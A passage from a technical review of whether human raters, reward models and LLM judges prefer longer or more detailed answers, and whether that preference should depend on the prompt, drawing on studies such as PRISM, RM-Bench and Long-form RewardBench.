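| Lists and headings | 1.93 | −0.50 | −0.54 | +0.25 |
| Refusals and AI disclaimers | −2.14 | +0.73 | +1.18 | −0.06 |
| Caution phrases | 0.05 | +0.01 | +0.41 | +0.49 |

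Of the five features, only length shifted in weight by a statistically significant amount in every column. None of the shifts for lists and headings was distinguishable from zero, so people seem to value formatting about equally whatever they ask.

The average weight covers all three kinds of conversation. If it is close to the mean of their separate weights, length was worth about 4.8 points in unguided conversations, 5.7 in those about values and 6.4 in those about controversial topics. With the effect of prompt length added, the weight would range from about 3.4 points for an unguided prompt one standard deviation shorter than average to 7.8 for a controversial prompt one standard deviation longer.

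In these data, the weight people give to length can more than double from one context to another, but it stays positive, so they still prefer longer responses. In an unguided conversation, the prompt would have to be about three and a half standard deviations shorter than average for that weight to reach zero.

This result may not apply to every kind of request. Chen and colleagues added the tests of context after writing their analysis plan and describe them as exploratory. PRISM's three kinds of conversation also don't correspond to task types. An unguided conversation could open with either "When was the election?" or "Why did they lose the election?", and both are short prompts. If people want a brief answer to the first and a detailed answer to the second, results grouped by PRISM's categories would average the two preferences.

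The responses were also short, with a median of 57 words, and a cap on length cut off about 13% of them mid-sentence. The median answer from one of the assistants in Cahyono's study was 482 words when the user had stated no preference. People who want more than 57 words may not want more than 482, and ratings of answers from 2023 can't show at what length people stop preferring longer answers.

The regression doesn't separate elaboration from verbosity, either. Participants perceived longer responses as more factual and informative and as covering more viewpoints. They may have been rewarding the information itself or taking length as a sign of it. The weight also fell to 1.84 in later turns of the conversations, where participants compared two responses from the same model, so the size of the preference evidently depends on which responses people choose between.

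### People who ask for shorter answers

Preference for length also depends on who is asking. PRISM's participants could write comments after each conversation, and Chen and colleagues used text rules to find requests for shorter or longer answers. They found at least one request for a shorter answer from 7% of participants and at least one for a longer answer from 24%. The rules missed most requests, catching an estimated 22% of those for shorter answers and 18% of those for longer ones when judged against a human coder.

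Even this patchy record predicted how people rated. The researchers scored each participant by taking the share of that person's other conversations that included a request for a shorter answer and subtracting the share that included a request for a longer one. A score one standard deviation higher went with a weight on length that was 0.78 points lower. The association also held when the score used only earlier conversations, so it doesn't depend on comments people wrote after the ratings.

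A person who asked for brevity in every conversation would have a weight 6.16 points lower than someone who never did. This difference is slightly more than the average weight of 5.56, so that person would be roughly indifferent to length. This is an extrapolation, because the score for brevity requests has a standard deviation of only about 0.13 and few participants come anywhere near the extreme.

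General statements of what people value were much less useful. Before their conversations, participants rated the importance of attributes such as factuality, creativity and helpfulness. The relative importance they gave these attributes had no detectable relation to the weight they put on length, so someone who wants short answers apparently has to ask for them explicitly.

Individual tastes are also hard to learn from ratings. Participants held a median of six conversations. Chen and colleagues estimated each person's weight on length separately from two halves of their conversations, and the correlation between the two estimates was only 0.02. A model that ignored individual differences ordered 65.8% of held-out pairs correctly. Adding each person's estimated weights lowered this accuracy by 0.02 percentage points, and adding their written requests raised it by 0.13. A more flexible model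 with no personal information was 1.11 points more accurate than the original model.

These differences are hidden context, of the kind *Distributional Preference Learning* describes, for a reward model that receives only the prompt and the response, and training will average over them. A system can avoid this by including the user's stated wish in the prompt, as the assistants with stored memories did in Cahyono's study. The reward model then has to apply that wish correctly, which depends more on following an instruction than on recognising a type of task.

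### The same style in different datasets

PRISM covers one group of raters and a narrow range of settings. Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *What's in My Human Feedback?*, compared seven preference datasets, using a method that finds the relevant features automatically instead of starting from a list. It works as follows:

1. An embedding model turns each response into a list of 1,536 numbers that represent its content. Subtracting one response's numbers from the other's describes how the pair differs.
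2. A sparse autoencoder, a small network that rebuilds its input from a few active components, learns to reconstruct these differences. It has 32 components for each dataset, and on average only four are active for a given pair.
3. A language model reads five pairs on which a component is strongly active and describes what distinguishes the responses, for example "uses emojis". A second model applies the description to 300 other pairs, and the researchers keep the component only if the labels match its activity better than chance.
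4. A logistic regression estimates how much each feature changes a response's chance of winning. It holds the difference in word count constant.

Because of the last step, the results concern style and detail at a given length. They matter here because reward models have to score detail as well as length, and because the results show how much preferences can change between settings.

Across the datasets, people favoured direct, relevant answers and preferred structured formatting to plain paragraphs. Most other preferences were specific to a dataset, and some reversed. Flippant jokes raised a response's chance of winning on Reddit and on LMArena, a public site where visitors compare answers from two models. They lowered it in PRISM and in HH-RLHF (Anthropic's comparisons of helpful and harmless answers). Reddit users also preferred a critical stance that emphasised negative consequences.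 Annotators disliked that stance in Community Alignment, where they chose among four answers written to express different values. LMArena's visitors liked an informal tone, while PRISM's participants disliked it more than any other feature in the comparison. Annotators also differed in how they treated uncertainty.

Several features describe how much detail a response gives. The figures below are changes in predicted win rate, in percentage points.

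| Dataset | Feature | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Reddit | Concise, direct advice without extra elaboration | +31 |
| Reddit | Long, detailed explanation or personal anecdote | +29 |
| Reddit | Detailed replies of several sentences, with explanations | −10 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF (safety) | Verbose, reflective essay instead of a direct answer | +10 |
| LMArena | Terse response | +5 |
| HH-RLHF | Verbose, detailed response | +2 |
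| Tulu 3 (mixed sources) | Short, minimal response | −34 |

The smaller figures may be noise, since only 7 of the 22 features described for LMArena reliably predicted people's choices. The control for length also treats ten extra words the same in a one-line reply as in an essay, so "short, minimal response" may still reflect some of the effect of length itself.

The Reddit rows give the strongest hint that the preference differs by task. Readers there rewarded concise advice and long explanations by almost the same amount, as we would expect if some posts call for one and some for the other. But the regression averages over posts, so it can't confirm this. The descriptions are also approximate, as Movva and colleagues acknowledge, and the −10 for detailed replies doesn't fit easily with the +29.

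It is also hard to say why preferences differ between datasets. Reddit and HH-RLHF differ in their prompts, raters and ways of producing responses, and any of these could explain a reversal. The responses matter because annotators can only express a preference about length or detail when the responses differ in those respects. Annotators for PRISM and Community Alignment received the same instruction to start conversations about values, but they saw different kinds of responses. PRISM's came from 21 models and differed mainly in style, tone and willingness to engage. Community Alignment's came from one model, which wrote four answers with diverse values, and differed mainly in content.

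Comparing requests within one dataset avoids some of this confusion. *Learning a Canonical Basis of Human Preferences from Binary Ratings* (2025) compares topics, plotting how often each of 21 categories of preference occurs in fields such as computer science or the arts against how often it occurs overall. But topics are no better a guide to task type than PRISM's conversation categories, because a question about the arts may ask for a date or an explanation. The Reddit communities that Bu and colleagues studied have the same limitation. Across them, the human preference for longer replies varied in strength but never reversed.

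People also disagree within a dataset. In Community Alignment, lists were far more popular than paragraphs overall, but Movva and colleagues estimate that 18% of annotators preferred paragraphs. No other feature divided annotators nearly as much. Learning this preference from 16 of an annotator's conversations improved predictions for that person by about one point. The gain was small but clearer than in PRISM, perhaps because formatting differences are easy to see and the researchers had more data on each person.

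### Whether knowing the prompt helps predict the choice

If people's preferences depend on the request, a model should predict their choices better when it receives the prompt as well as the responses. Movva and colleagues found that adding the prompt made little difference. Averaged over the datasets, the AUC (0.5 for guessing, 1 for perfect prediction) was 0.717 for embeddings of the responses alone, 0.722 when the embeddings also covered the prompt, and 0.726 when they added explicit interaction terms between prompt and response.

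Taken at face value, this counts against the idea of prompt-conditioned weights. It would also explain Cai and colleagues' finding that most of reward models' choices stay the same when a random prompt replaces the real one. If the responses alone predict the labels almost as well, training does little to make a network use the prompt.

Movva and colleagues offer an explanation that is consistent with the interaction. A response usually reveals what the user asked for, so a predictor can adjust to the request without seeing it. An answer that opens "For a trip to Rome under $1000" reveals both the destination and the budget, and "About ten minutes" could only answer a question about time. This doesn't always work. The longer egg answer, with its advice about cold water, would be a natural reply to either "How long?" or "Teach me".

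The type of predictor also matters, because a logistic regression on the difference between two embeddings can only take a weighted sum of its components. As with the bonus f(x), anything that depends on the prompt alone either cancels or doesn't help predict which response is better. Including the prompt in the embedded text helps only if the embedding model has already combined prompt and response in a useful way. The interaction terms supply such combinations directly, and they raised the AUC on HH-RLHF from 0.647 to 0.674. The simple predictors also trailed a fine-tuned reward model by the most on HH-RLHF, where the reward model reached 0.789. The reward model takes both prompt and response as input, which could explain some of that gap, but it is also more powerful in other ways.

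The most important limit is the choice of prompts. Before the analysis, Movva and colleagues removed questions with objectively correct answers, such as those in maths and coding, because correctness could dominate the choice and embeddings are unlikely to capture it. This is reasonable for studying subjective preferences, but it would also have removed many of the requests for which a short answer is most clearly right, such as a question about the date of an election. The remaining prompts were mostly advice, opinion and conversation. The result suggests that the prompt adds little within that range, but it doesn't show how much the prompt adds when the tasks range from factual questions to requests for an explanation.

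### When the preferred answer is the longer one

Even a stable human preference for length in some field would not prove that longer answers are better there. *Preferred, Not Safer* (Elhassan, Sasu and colleagues, 2026) analysed 26,804 blind comparisons between 13 language models' answers to medical questions. More than 700 clinicians in at least 28 countries made the comparisons. They also scored answers from −2 to +2 on criteria including accuracy and harmlessness, where a negative score means a clinically meaningful failure.

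The preferred answers were systematically longer, but clinicians gave a failing score for harmlessness to 49.7% of long answers and 22.6% of short ones. For accuracy, they failed 49.6% of long answers and 24.1% of short ones.

The comparison of long and short answers doesn't adjust for the difficulty of the case or the type of task, so it doesn't show that length makes an answer dangerous. Difficult cases may lead to both longer answers and more mistakes, and failures on harmlessness rose from 22.0% for short case descriptions to 36.9% for long ones. The models also faced different tasks, and only some had to interpret heart recordings, where 89.9% of answers failed on at least one of the two criteria.

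Scores that one clinician gave to both answers in a pair are better evidence, because both answers address the same case. The study has 5,168 such pairs. Clinicians preferred the answer they had scored lower on harmlessness in only 4.0% of them. But the preferred answer scored no higher on harmlessness in 46.0% of pairs, and it had no advantage on any of the safety criteria in about a fifth, so clinicians chose those answers for other reasons.

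Elhassan and colleagues predicted the choices from two groups of features. Accuracy and harmlessness gave a pseudo-R² of 0.551, a measure of fit on which 0 means no better than guessing. Length, clarity and completeness gave 0.588, and all the features together gave 0.731. The two groups overlap heavily in what they predict, since their separate figures add up to far more than the combined one. Adding length, clarity and completeness to accuracy and harmlessness raises the pseudo-R² by about 0.18, while adding accuracy and harmlessness to the other group raises it by about 0.14.

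The researchers call length, clarity and completeness "surface" features. That label is debatable, since a complete answer to a medical question may be longer because it covers what the patient needs. They report no separate effect for length, so we can't tell how much of the clinicians' preference was for elaboration and how much was for the appearance of thoroughness.

Another result suggests that experts find long answers harder to judge. Across models, higher preference scores went with higher accuracy when answers were short (a correlation of 0.62) but not when they were long (0.01). Both correlations are very uncertain because there were so few models. If the pattern is real, preference labels are least reliable for the requests that attract the longest answers, and those labels are the weakest evidence from which a reward model could learn how much weight to give length. That would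 support removing length from the score, though the methods for doing so would also discard whatever the clinicians were right to value in a fuller answer.

### The interaction next to the main effect

The case for a prompt-conditioned weight on length depends on how much that weight varies compared with its average. If it varies little, one constant weight does nearly as well. Of these sources, only PRISM has the figures for a rough comparison. The first two rows of the table below are calculated from the weights already given. For the other two, Chen and colleagues estimated the spread directly, on a scale that adjusts for how widely each person's ratings vary. The scales differ between rows, so only the last column is comparable.

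| What varies | Average weight | Standard deviation of the weight | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task type, in the invented example | 0.49 | 0.90 | 1.8 |
| Conversation type and prompt length, in PRISM | 5.56 | 1.5 | 0.3 |
| Any difference between one person's conversations, in PRISM | 0.23 | 0.17 | 0.7 |
| Differences between people, in PRISM | 0.23 | 0.17 | 0.7 |

The weight on length varies with the measured context, with a spread about a quarter the size of the average weight. In the invented example, where the weight changed sign between tasks, the spread was nearly twice the average. On this evidence, the interaction between context and length is real but much smaller than the main effect of length, and a reward model that learned only the shifts measured in PRISM would gain little over one with a single positive weight.

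The third row shows that conversations differ by more than their type and prompt length can explain. If the weights follow a normal distribution, a typical person would prefer the shorter answer in about 9% of conversations. Including differences between people raises this to about 17%. A preference for shorter answers may therefore be fairly common, even though none of the measured categories isolates it.

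It is unknown how much of this variation comes from the request. With fewer than four responses per conversation, the estimate also reflects chance, such as the longest response happening to contain a mistake. The 9% is best read as a rough upper limit on what knowing the request could reveal about a typical person in these data. The limit could be higher in a dataset with more factual questions.

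If the aim is to predict people's ratings, the same figures favor giving length a constant weight equal to the average over the proposal to give it none. The average would be closer to the true weight than zero would be in about three-quarters of a typical person's conversations. This advantage holds for answers of around 57 words, and only to the extent that people are right to reward the longer ones.

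## Whether current reward models follow these differences

PRISM's participants gave length more weight in some conversations than in others. A reward model that had learned this would also weigh length differently from one request to the next. To test whether a model does this, researchers need responses that differ in little besides length.

### Rewriting a response twice

Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, made such counterfactual pairs with GPT-4o. A language model that lengthens an answer usually changes other things too, such as the tone or the order of the points. Comparing the original with the rewrite would count those changes as effects of length. The researchers therefore used a procedure called RATE, which rewrites twice:

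1. GPT-4o answers the question.
2. It rewrites the answer to make it longer, with an instruction to change nothing else.
3. It rewrites the longer version to make it shorter, again with an instruction to change nothing else.
4. The reward model scores the two rewrites and ignores the original answer.

Both versions now carry the rewriter's habits, which should largely cancel in the comparison.

The length test used 100 questions from Chatbot Arena (now LMArena). The four reward models were built on Gemma and Llama models of 2 to 27 billion parameters, and all were trained on the same preference dataset, Skywork v0.2. Three paid raters also judged each pair.

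On average, the reward models scored the longer version higher in 60.1% of pairs. People preferred it in 33.7% of the 89 pairs that had a majority verdict. With so few pairs, the human figure could plausibly be anywhere from 24% to 44%, but even 44% is well below the reward models' figure.

PRISM's participants mostly favoured longer responses, while these raters mostly favoured shorter ones. The results are compatible because PRISM's responses were short and differed in content, whereas GPT-4o's answers were probably much fuller even before they were lengthened, and the rewriting was supposed to add no content. It did add some, though, and in the paper's example it expanded a sentence on the benefits of exercise to include jogging, cycling, 30 minutes a day and cortisol levels. The raters may therefore have been rejecting unneeded detail as well as padding.

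The raters also disagreed with one another. The agreement rate that Bharadwaj and colleagues report for length implies that all three made the same choice on only about one pair in six, though they could also answer "tie", which makes full agreement rarer. A reward model can't match the majority verdict closely when the majority is often two to one.

Reward models disagreed with people even more over jargon and vagueness than over length. They preferred the version with more jargon in 47.5% of pairs, compared with 20.9% for people, and their choices conflicted with the human majority in more than half of the pairs. Unrelated choices made at those rates would conflict in about 49% of pairs, so the reward models' choices on jargon were almost no help in predicting people's.

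The vagueness test, which is more relevant to detail, compared answers that touched on many aspects of a topic with answers of roughly the same length that went deeper into a single aspect. Reward models chose the broad version about 61% of the time and again disagreed with people on more than half of the pairs. Their scores seem to depend more on how much an answer mentions than on how much it explains. However, all these questions were about language-processing research, and three of the paper's authors supplied the human judgements.

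Bharadwaj and colleagues also correlated length, list formatting, jargon, flattery and vagueness with the choices made by people and by a reward model. A positive correlation means that the response with more of the feature tends to win. The average correlation across the five features was −0.12 for people and +0.36 for the reward model. The training data may explain part of the gap. In a sample of 2,500 Skywork pairs, when only one response had a list, that response was chosen 65.5% of the time, compared with 54.4% when only one had jargon.

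### A repair that changes the rate but not the choices

To correct the reward models, Bharadwaj and colleagues took training pairs in which neither response showed a given bias and had GPT-4o add it to the rejected response. The new pairs train the reward model to prefer the original chosen response even when the rejected one is longer, vaguer or has more jargon. After further training on these pairs, average disagreement with people fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, and scores on RewardBench hardly changed.

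Nearly all of that improvement came from jargon, where disagreement fell by 17 points, and vagueness, where it fell by 23. For length, the reward models chose the longer version 15.2 points less often than before, but their disagreement with people fell by only 3.4 points (95% confidence interval from a fall of 17.8 points to a rise of 11.0).

Disagreement could fall that much without the reward models getting any better at telling which questions deserve a longer answer. Suppose a reward model picks the longer version in 60.1% of pairs, independently of what people chose. It will disagree with them 53% of the time. If it lowers its rate to 44.9%, still independently of their choices, disagreement drops to 48%. The lower rate alone therefore reduces disagreement by about five points, more than the repair did. The reward models moved closer to people's overall rate of choosing longer answers,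 but there is no evidence in the data that they got better at choosing them on the right questions.

The method does little to help reward models follow these differences. In every new pair, the lengthened response is the rejected one, whatever the question, so this is another uniform correction. The test also contained only single-sentence questions, and the results combine requests for a fact with requests for an explanation.

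### Newer reward models and verbose mathematics

In mathematics, several newer reward models have the opposite bias. *One Bias After Another* compares concise and verbose correct solutions with incorrect ones on GSM8K, a set of school word problems. Llama 3.1 8B generated the solutions by attempting each problem 100 times, then lengthened the correct one to produce the verbose version. The concise correct solutions averaged 171 words, the incorrect ones 184 and the verbose correct ones 477.

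The researchers measured how often each reward model scored the correct solution above the incorrect one, first using the concise version and then the verbose one. A reward model that scored only correctness would do equally well both times. The last two columns show the results after a correction.

| Reward model | Concise | Verbose | Concise, corrected | Verbose, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
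| DeBERTa | 49.5% | 83.7% | 45.8% | 46.6% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 79.3% | 67.5% | 78.9% | 75.9% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.9% | 71.0% | 84.5% | 81.4% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.2% | 56.2% | 81.9% | 75.5% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 75.2% | 67.7% | 75.3% | 69.8% |

DeBERTa, which OpenAssistant released in 2023, shows the traditional bias toward long answers. It can't distinguish a correct solution from an incorrect one of similar length, so its 83.7% on verbose solutions comes from their length. The four newer models can make this distinction, but they lose 7.5 to 25 points when the correct solution is verbose. Their developers had selected training data to remove the preference for long answers, and the researchers suspect that this overcorrected.

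Someone who wants the answer to a school problem may well prefer 171 words to 477, so a length weight that depends on the prompt should arguably be negative here, but not large enough to outweigh the credit for a correct answer. The small rewriting model may also have introduced mistakes or confusing steps, which would justify part of the penalty.

Reward models favoured length on general questions in one experiment and penalised it in mathematics in the other, as a task-dependent weight would require, but the two experiments also used different reward models. Bharadwaj and colleagues tested models trained on an earlier Skywork dataset, before the more intensive curation behind the versions in the table. Either the tasks or the reward models could explain the change of sign. Running the same reward models through both tests would show which does.

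### Finding a length direction and removing it

The correction in the table works on the reward model's internal state at the last token, a long list of numbers, h. The researchers find a direction in this space that stands for length, then remove it:

1. They record h for a set of verbose correct solutions and for the concise solutions to the same problems.
2. They subtract the average of the concise states from the average of the verbose ones and scale the result to length one. This gives the direction p.
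3. For any new response, they compute p·h, which measures how far its state lies along p.
4. They replace h with h − (p·h)p, which has no component along p, and let the final layer compute the score as usual.

If the final layer is linear, with weights v, its score is v·h plus a constant. The new score is then

r_new = r − (v·p)(p·h)

Here v·p is the amount the final layer adds to the score for each unit along the length direction. It is positive for a reward model that rewards verbosity and negative for one that penalises it. Suppose v·p is −0.5 and p·h is 4 for a verbose solution and 1 for a concise one. The length direction then lowers the verbose solution's score by 2 points and the concise one's by 0.5, and the projection removes both penalties.

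The same method works when the developer doesn't know how score varies with length, because it never fits a curve to the relation. It also needs few labelled examples. The researchers used it to find directions for hedging and answer position.

The projection's correction could vary with the prompt even though p and v·p are the same for every prompt, because it also depends on p·h, and the network's representation of a response could depend on the prompt. If earlier layers computed whether a response is longer than the request needs, a 200-word answer might have a large p·h for a question about a date and a p·h near zero for a request to explain inflation. The two values would be equal if those layers computed only length.

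A separate check shows that a single direction captures most of the length information in the maths data. A simple classifier distinguished verbose solutions from concise ones almost perfectly in the four newer models, with an AUC of at least 0.996. After the researchers removed one direction, the AUC fell to between 0.51 and 0.66 in three of them, not far from the 0.5 expected from guessing, and to 0.77 in Skywork-Qwen-0.6B. The check used only maths solutions, so it doesn't show whether the same direction represents length in an essay or a recipe.

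### The same direction outside mathematics

The researchers tested the maths direction on RewardBench 2, which covers a broad mix of prompts, by measuring the rank correlation between score and response length before and after removing the direction. They also measured the correlation within sets of 64 responses to the same prompt, using general instructions from AlpacaEval and problems from GSM8K. The last two columns of the table give the averages of these within-set correlations before any correction.

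| Reward model | RewardBench 2, before | RewardBench 2, after | Within a prompt, AlpacaEval | Within a prompt, GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 0.611 | 0.067 | 0.168 | 0.297 |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 0.465 | 0.496 | 0.088 | −0.024 |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 0.296 | 0.305 | 0.065 | −0.005 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 0.369 | 0.441 | −0.061 | 0.030 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 0.267 | 0.305 | 0.134 | 0.022 |

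AllenAI-Llama-8B penalised verbose maths solutions more than any other model did, yet its scores on RewardBench 2 correlated positively with length, and removing the length direction raised that correlation from 0.369 to 0.441. The model may represent length differently by task, so that verbosity lowers the score of a maths solution but raises the score of a general answer.

The rise in correlation is instead evidence that at least part of what these models represent as verbosity is common to both kinds of prompt. Removing a penalty on verbosity raises the scores of long responses wherever the penalty applied, so we would expect a higher correlation if the same penalty operated on RewardBench 2. If the maths direction had been irrelevant there, removing it would have changed little. The DeBERTa result also supports this, since removing a direction learned only from maths solutions eliminated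 nearly all of the model's preference for length on RewardBench 2.

Before the correction, the model's scores correlate positively with length, which seems odd for a model that penalises verbosity. Longer responses on RewardBench 2 may be better, in which case a good reward model should score them higher on average. The correlation also pools responses to different prompts, as ODIN's penalty does, so it partly reflects how the model scores responses to prompts that tend to get long answers.

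On AlpacaEval, the average size of the correlation across the five models was 0.32 with all prompts pooled but 0.10 within a prompt. For AllenAI-Llama-8B, the correlation within a prompt was slightly negative. Most of its 0.369 correlation on RewardBench 2 could therefore come from differences between prompts, but the AlpacaEval figures can't confirm this.

The last two columns are better for comparing tasks. All three Skywork models have a small positive correlation on general instructions and almost none in mathematics, as we would expect if they gave length more credit on general requests. The other two models show the reverse. These are also natural responses from a small Llama model, so their quality may vary with length. An attempt at a maths problem may be long because it went wrong, which would lower the correlation even if the reward model gave length the same weight in both tasks.

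Another hint that length directions differ by task is that the researchers didn't reuse the one from mathematics for the AlpacaEval tests. They learned new directions from AlpacaEval responses, because the dataset used to find the direction matters for open-ended requests. Measuring the angle between the two directions would show how similar they are. On balance, though, a shared penalty on verbosity, combined with ordinary differences in quality and prompts, could explain the RewardBench 2 figures without the reward model having learned when length is welcome.

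### Benchmarks that cross style with domain

*RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) varies style and correctness separately in chat, code, mathematics and safety. For each prompt, GPT-4o wrote a correct and an incorrect response in each of three styles: concise, detailed in plain text, and detailed with Markdown formatting. Pairing every correct version with every incorrect one gives nine comparisons per prompt.

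In one example from the paper, a reward model gave 4.48 to a correct sentence on Schrödinger's cat and 4.47 to a version that replaced "superposition" with "entanglement". Adding a closing phrase about the paradoxical nature of quantum mechanics raised the false version's score to 4.66, above the correct sentence's. Across the benchmark, a leading reward model at the time scored the correct response higher in only 46.6% of the comparisons where the incorrect response had the more elaborate style.

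RM-Bench reports accuracy for each domain, but these figures don't directly show how the weight on length varies, because the difference in length between styles also varies. In chat, correct responses average 40 tokens in the concise style and 351 in the detailed plain-text style, almost nine times as many. In code, they average 503 and 628. A reward model that gave length the same weight everywhere would therefore make far more style-related errors in chat than in code. The concise responses are also summaries of the detailed ones, so they contain less information as well as fewer words.

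The effect of each extra token also depends on how short the texts are. *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (2026) includes a test on utilitarian judgements with very short texts, and every reward model in its length analysis preferred the longer one. Each extra token added 0.07 to 0.14 to the log-odds of winning. At that rate, ten more tokens would raise an even chance of winning to between 67% and 80%. The explanations in the worked example needed 50 to 100 tokens for the same effect. Accuracy at equal length still stayed within 0.03 of the original figure, so a strong preference for length does not necessarily change accuracy much on a particular test.

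An attempt to correct a reward model on RM-Bench gives better evidence that domains need different treatment. In *Patterning in Practice*, Wang, Donoway and Murfet (2026) trained a reward model based on Gemma 2 9B, then estimated how giving more weight to each training pair would change the model's errors on each part of the benchmark. They used these estimates to calculate a new weight for every pair that should lower accuracy where style favours the correct response and raise it where style favours the incorrect one, then retrained the model on the reweighted data.

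They did this once with the same three targets for all domains, one for each relation between style and correctness. They also did it with separate targets for chat, code, mathematics, harmful requests and harmless requests that sound alarming. The first three columns of results show accuracy when style favours the correct response, when both responses have the same style, and when style favours the incorrect response.

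| Training data | Style favours correct | Same style | Style favours incorrect | RM-Bench overall | RewardBench 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 87.6% | 70.6% | 42.4% | 66.9% | 77.4% |
| Same targets for all domains | 73.6% | 69.1% | 56.6% | 66.4% | 76.0% |
| Separate targets by domain | 82.0% | 71.2% | 52.6% | 68.6% | 73.1% |

With the same targets everywhere, the model gained 14 points in one column and lost 14 in another, a trade-off similar to the one from calibration on the same benchmark. Its accuracy also fell sharply on harmless requests that sound alarming, such as how to kill an enemy in a video game. For these requests, the correct response is a full answer and the incorrect one is a refusal, so a general push against elaborate answers may have favored refusals. Wang and colleagues traced most of the drop to a small class of training pairs and confirmed this by removing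 them.

Separate targets kept most of the gain with less than half the loss, and overall accuracy rose. This supports the view that a correction for style should depend on the kind of request. But the researchers chose the weights using RM-Bench, and the version with separate targets did worst on RewardBench 2. It may have adapted to RM-Bench's five categories without learning more generally when elaborate answers are appropriate.

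### Long answers

RM-Bench's longest responses average about 700 tokens. *Long-form RewardBench* (Huang, He and colleagues, 2026) tests reward models on much longer ones in five kinds of task. The reward model has to pick the best of four responses in every kind except reasoning, where it chooses between two. Two of the newer models from the maths experiment both score 71.5% overall but have very different strengths.

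| | Question answering | Answers from retrieved documents | Chat | Writing | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 85.9% | 57.7% | 74.9% | 74.5% | 71.7% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 54.0% | 74.5% | 72.5% | 78.8% | 72.9% |
| Average tokens, preferred response | 1,463 | 995 | 2,286 | 2,779 | 6,182 |
| Average tokens, rejected responses | 1,013 | 640 | 1,719 | 2,090 | 5,878 |

The reversal between the first two tasks must come from a difference in content, prompt source or labels, not from a general preference for length. The preferred responses are around 50% longer than the rejected ones in both tasks, so a stronger preference for length would give one reward model an advantage over the other in both. The results also show that one overall score can hide gaps of more than 25 points between tasks.

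AllenAI-Llama-8B penalizes verbose mathematics heavily, but it also does well on writing and chat, where the preferred response is about a third longer. The penalty may apply more to padding than to length, or it may be weaker outside mathematics. Results on this benchmark can't distinguish these explanations, because the responses come from more than 15 models and differ in many ways besides length.

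Language models also chose which response counts as better, except in reasoning. GPT-4o wrote weighted criteria for each instruction and scored the responses, and Gemini 2.5 Pro checked the resulting pairs. Such rubrics tend to favour answers that cover more. Huang, He and colleagues argue that preferred responses being longer doesn't necessarily indicate a bias, since detail matters in long-form tasks. That is reasonable for these prompts, which they selected partly because earlier responses to them were long. They also discarded every response under 200 tokens, so the benchmark doesn't test whether a reward model can recognise that a short answer is enough.

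The researchers also tested whether a reward model can still find mistakes in very long text. They inserted a factual error or harmful statement into one copy of a response of 1,000 to 8,000 tokens, and a harmless counterpart at the same point in another copy. GPT-4o, acting as a judge, became less accurate as responses grew longer. A conventional Skywork reward model lost less accuracy, though it detected errors near the end more often than earlier ones. If this model prefers long answers, the cause wouldn't be a general failure to process them.

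### Language models as judges

Language models that compare answers in words aren't reward models in the narrow sense, but developers use their verdicts in similar ways, and researchers have tested them more recently. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026) had eight models answer 620 questions from practising physicians and conduct 200 simulated consultations. The same eight models then ranked the results. They compared answers to the same question ranked by the same judge, adjusted for which model wrote each answer, and estimated how a doubling of length was associated with rank.

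Longer responses ranked higher in both single answers and consultations, and the association was about twice as strong in consultations of four or more turns as in single answers. For single answers, greater length was associated with an improvement of 1.31 places in a ranking of eight. For consultations, the improvement was 1.66 places after two turns, 2.83 after four, 3.00 after six and 2.70 after eight.

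The study also measured self-preference, which is how much higher a judge ranks its own model's answer than other judges rank it. Judges showed less self-preference on unusually long single answers and more on unusually long consultations. The setting therefore seems to change more than one of the effects of length.

These are associations in natural text, though. A doctor who writes more during a consultation may have asked more useful questions, which would justify a larger reward for length there. The physicians' review is incomplete, so there is no human ranking to compare with the judges' rankings.

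Experiments that deliberately change the length of answers find large differences between judges. *Judging the Judges* (2026) tested pairs in which one answer had added filler and pairs in which one was missing content. Gemini and Llama judges favoured the padded answers, a Claude judge slightly favoured the shorter ones and GPT-4o was close to neutral. Every judge could detect missing content, preferring the complete answer to the incomplete one in at least 88% of cases.

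Judges also seem to have changed over time in the same direction as reward models. In the main verbosity test of *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026), adding verbosity changed 16 verdicts in 100 beyond chance for GPT-3.5 Turbo, but no more than 3 in 100 for any of five judges from 2026. But when the better response was the one made more verbose, all five 2026 judges exceeded the study's bias threshold of 5 changed verdicts in 100, and neither of the two older judges did. The newer judges may penalise a good answer for its wordiness, as the newer reward models do in mathematics.

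### Gaps in the range of tasks

None of these experiments changes length alone on both factual questions and requests for an explanation, the comparison that matters most for a prompt-conditioned weight. The maths experiment controls content best but covers only one kind of task. Bharadwaj and colleagues have human judgements but don't separate the questions by type. RM-Bench has four domains, but a prompt in its chat domain can call for either a fact or an explanation.

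The largest gap in testing is for requests with naturally short answers. *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?* (2026) introduces YapBench, which measures how much chatbots write in reply to 304 prompts for which a short answer is ideal. Nobody appears to have used these prompts to test whether reward models prefer the short answers. Translation, summarising, classification, practical advice and emotional support also lack controlled tests of length. Long-form RewardBench includes creative writing, but has no versions of the responses that differ only in length.

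RM-Bench already has some of the material for a better test, because it contains a concise and a detailed correct response to each prompt. A researcher could compare the scores of these two responses directly instead of comparing each with an incorrect response. The prompts would need labels for the kind of answer they call for, and people would need to say which of the two correct responses they preferred. A third version, the concise response padded to the length of the detailed one, would show whether a reward model that favours detailed explanations is responding to the information or only to the extra words.

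## Hedging, where the right amount depends on what is known

The wording of a request usually indicates roughly how long the answer should be. It is a much poorer guide to how much the answer should hedge, because the value of a hedge depends on whether the answer is correct and how sure anyone can be of it. If someone asks for the capital of Australia, "The answer is Canberra" needs no hedge. "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is Sydney" is wrong, but the hedge at least gives the reader a reason to check.

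*One Bias After Another* gives an ideal ranking for a reward model that is capable of the task:

1. correct and direct
2. correct and hedged
3. wrong and hedged
4. wrong and direct

### Why the prompt is not enough

Suppose a reward model handled hedging as the earlier formula handles length, with a weight computed from the prompt:

r(x, y) = q(x, y) + w(x) · hedge(y)

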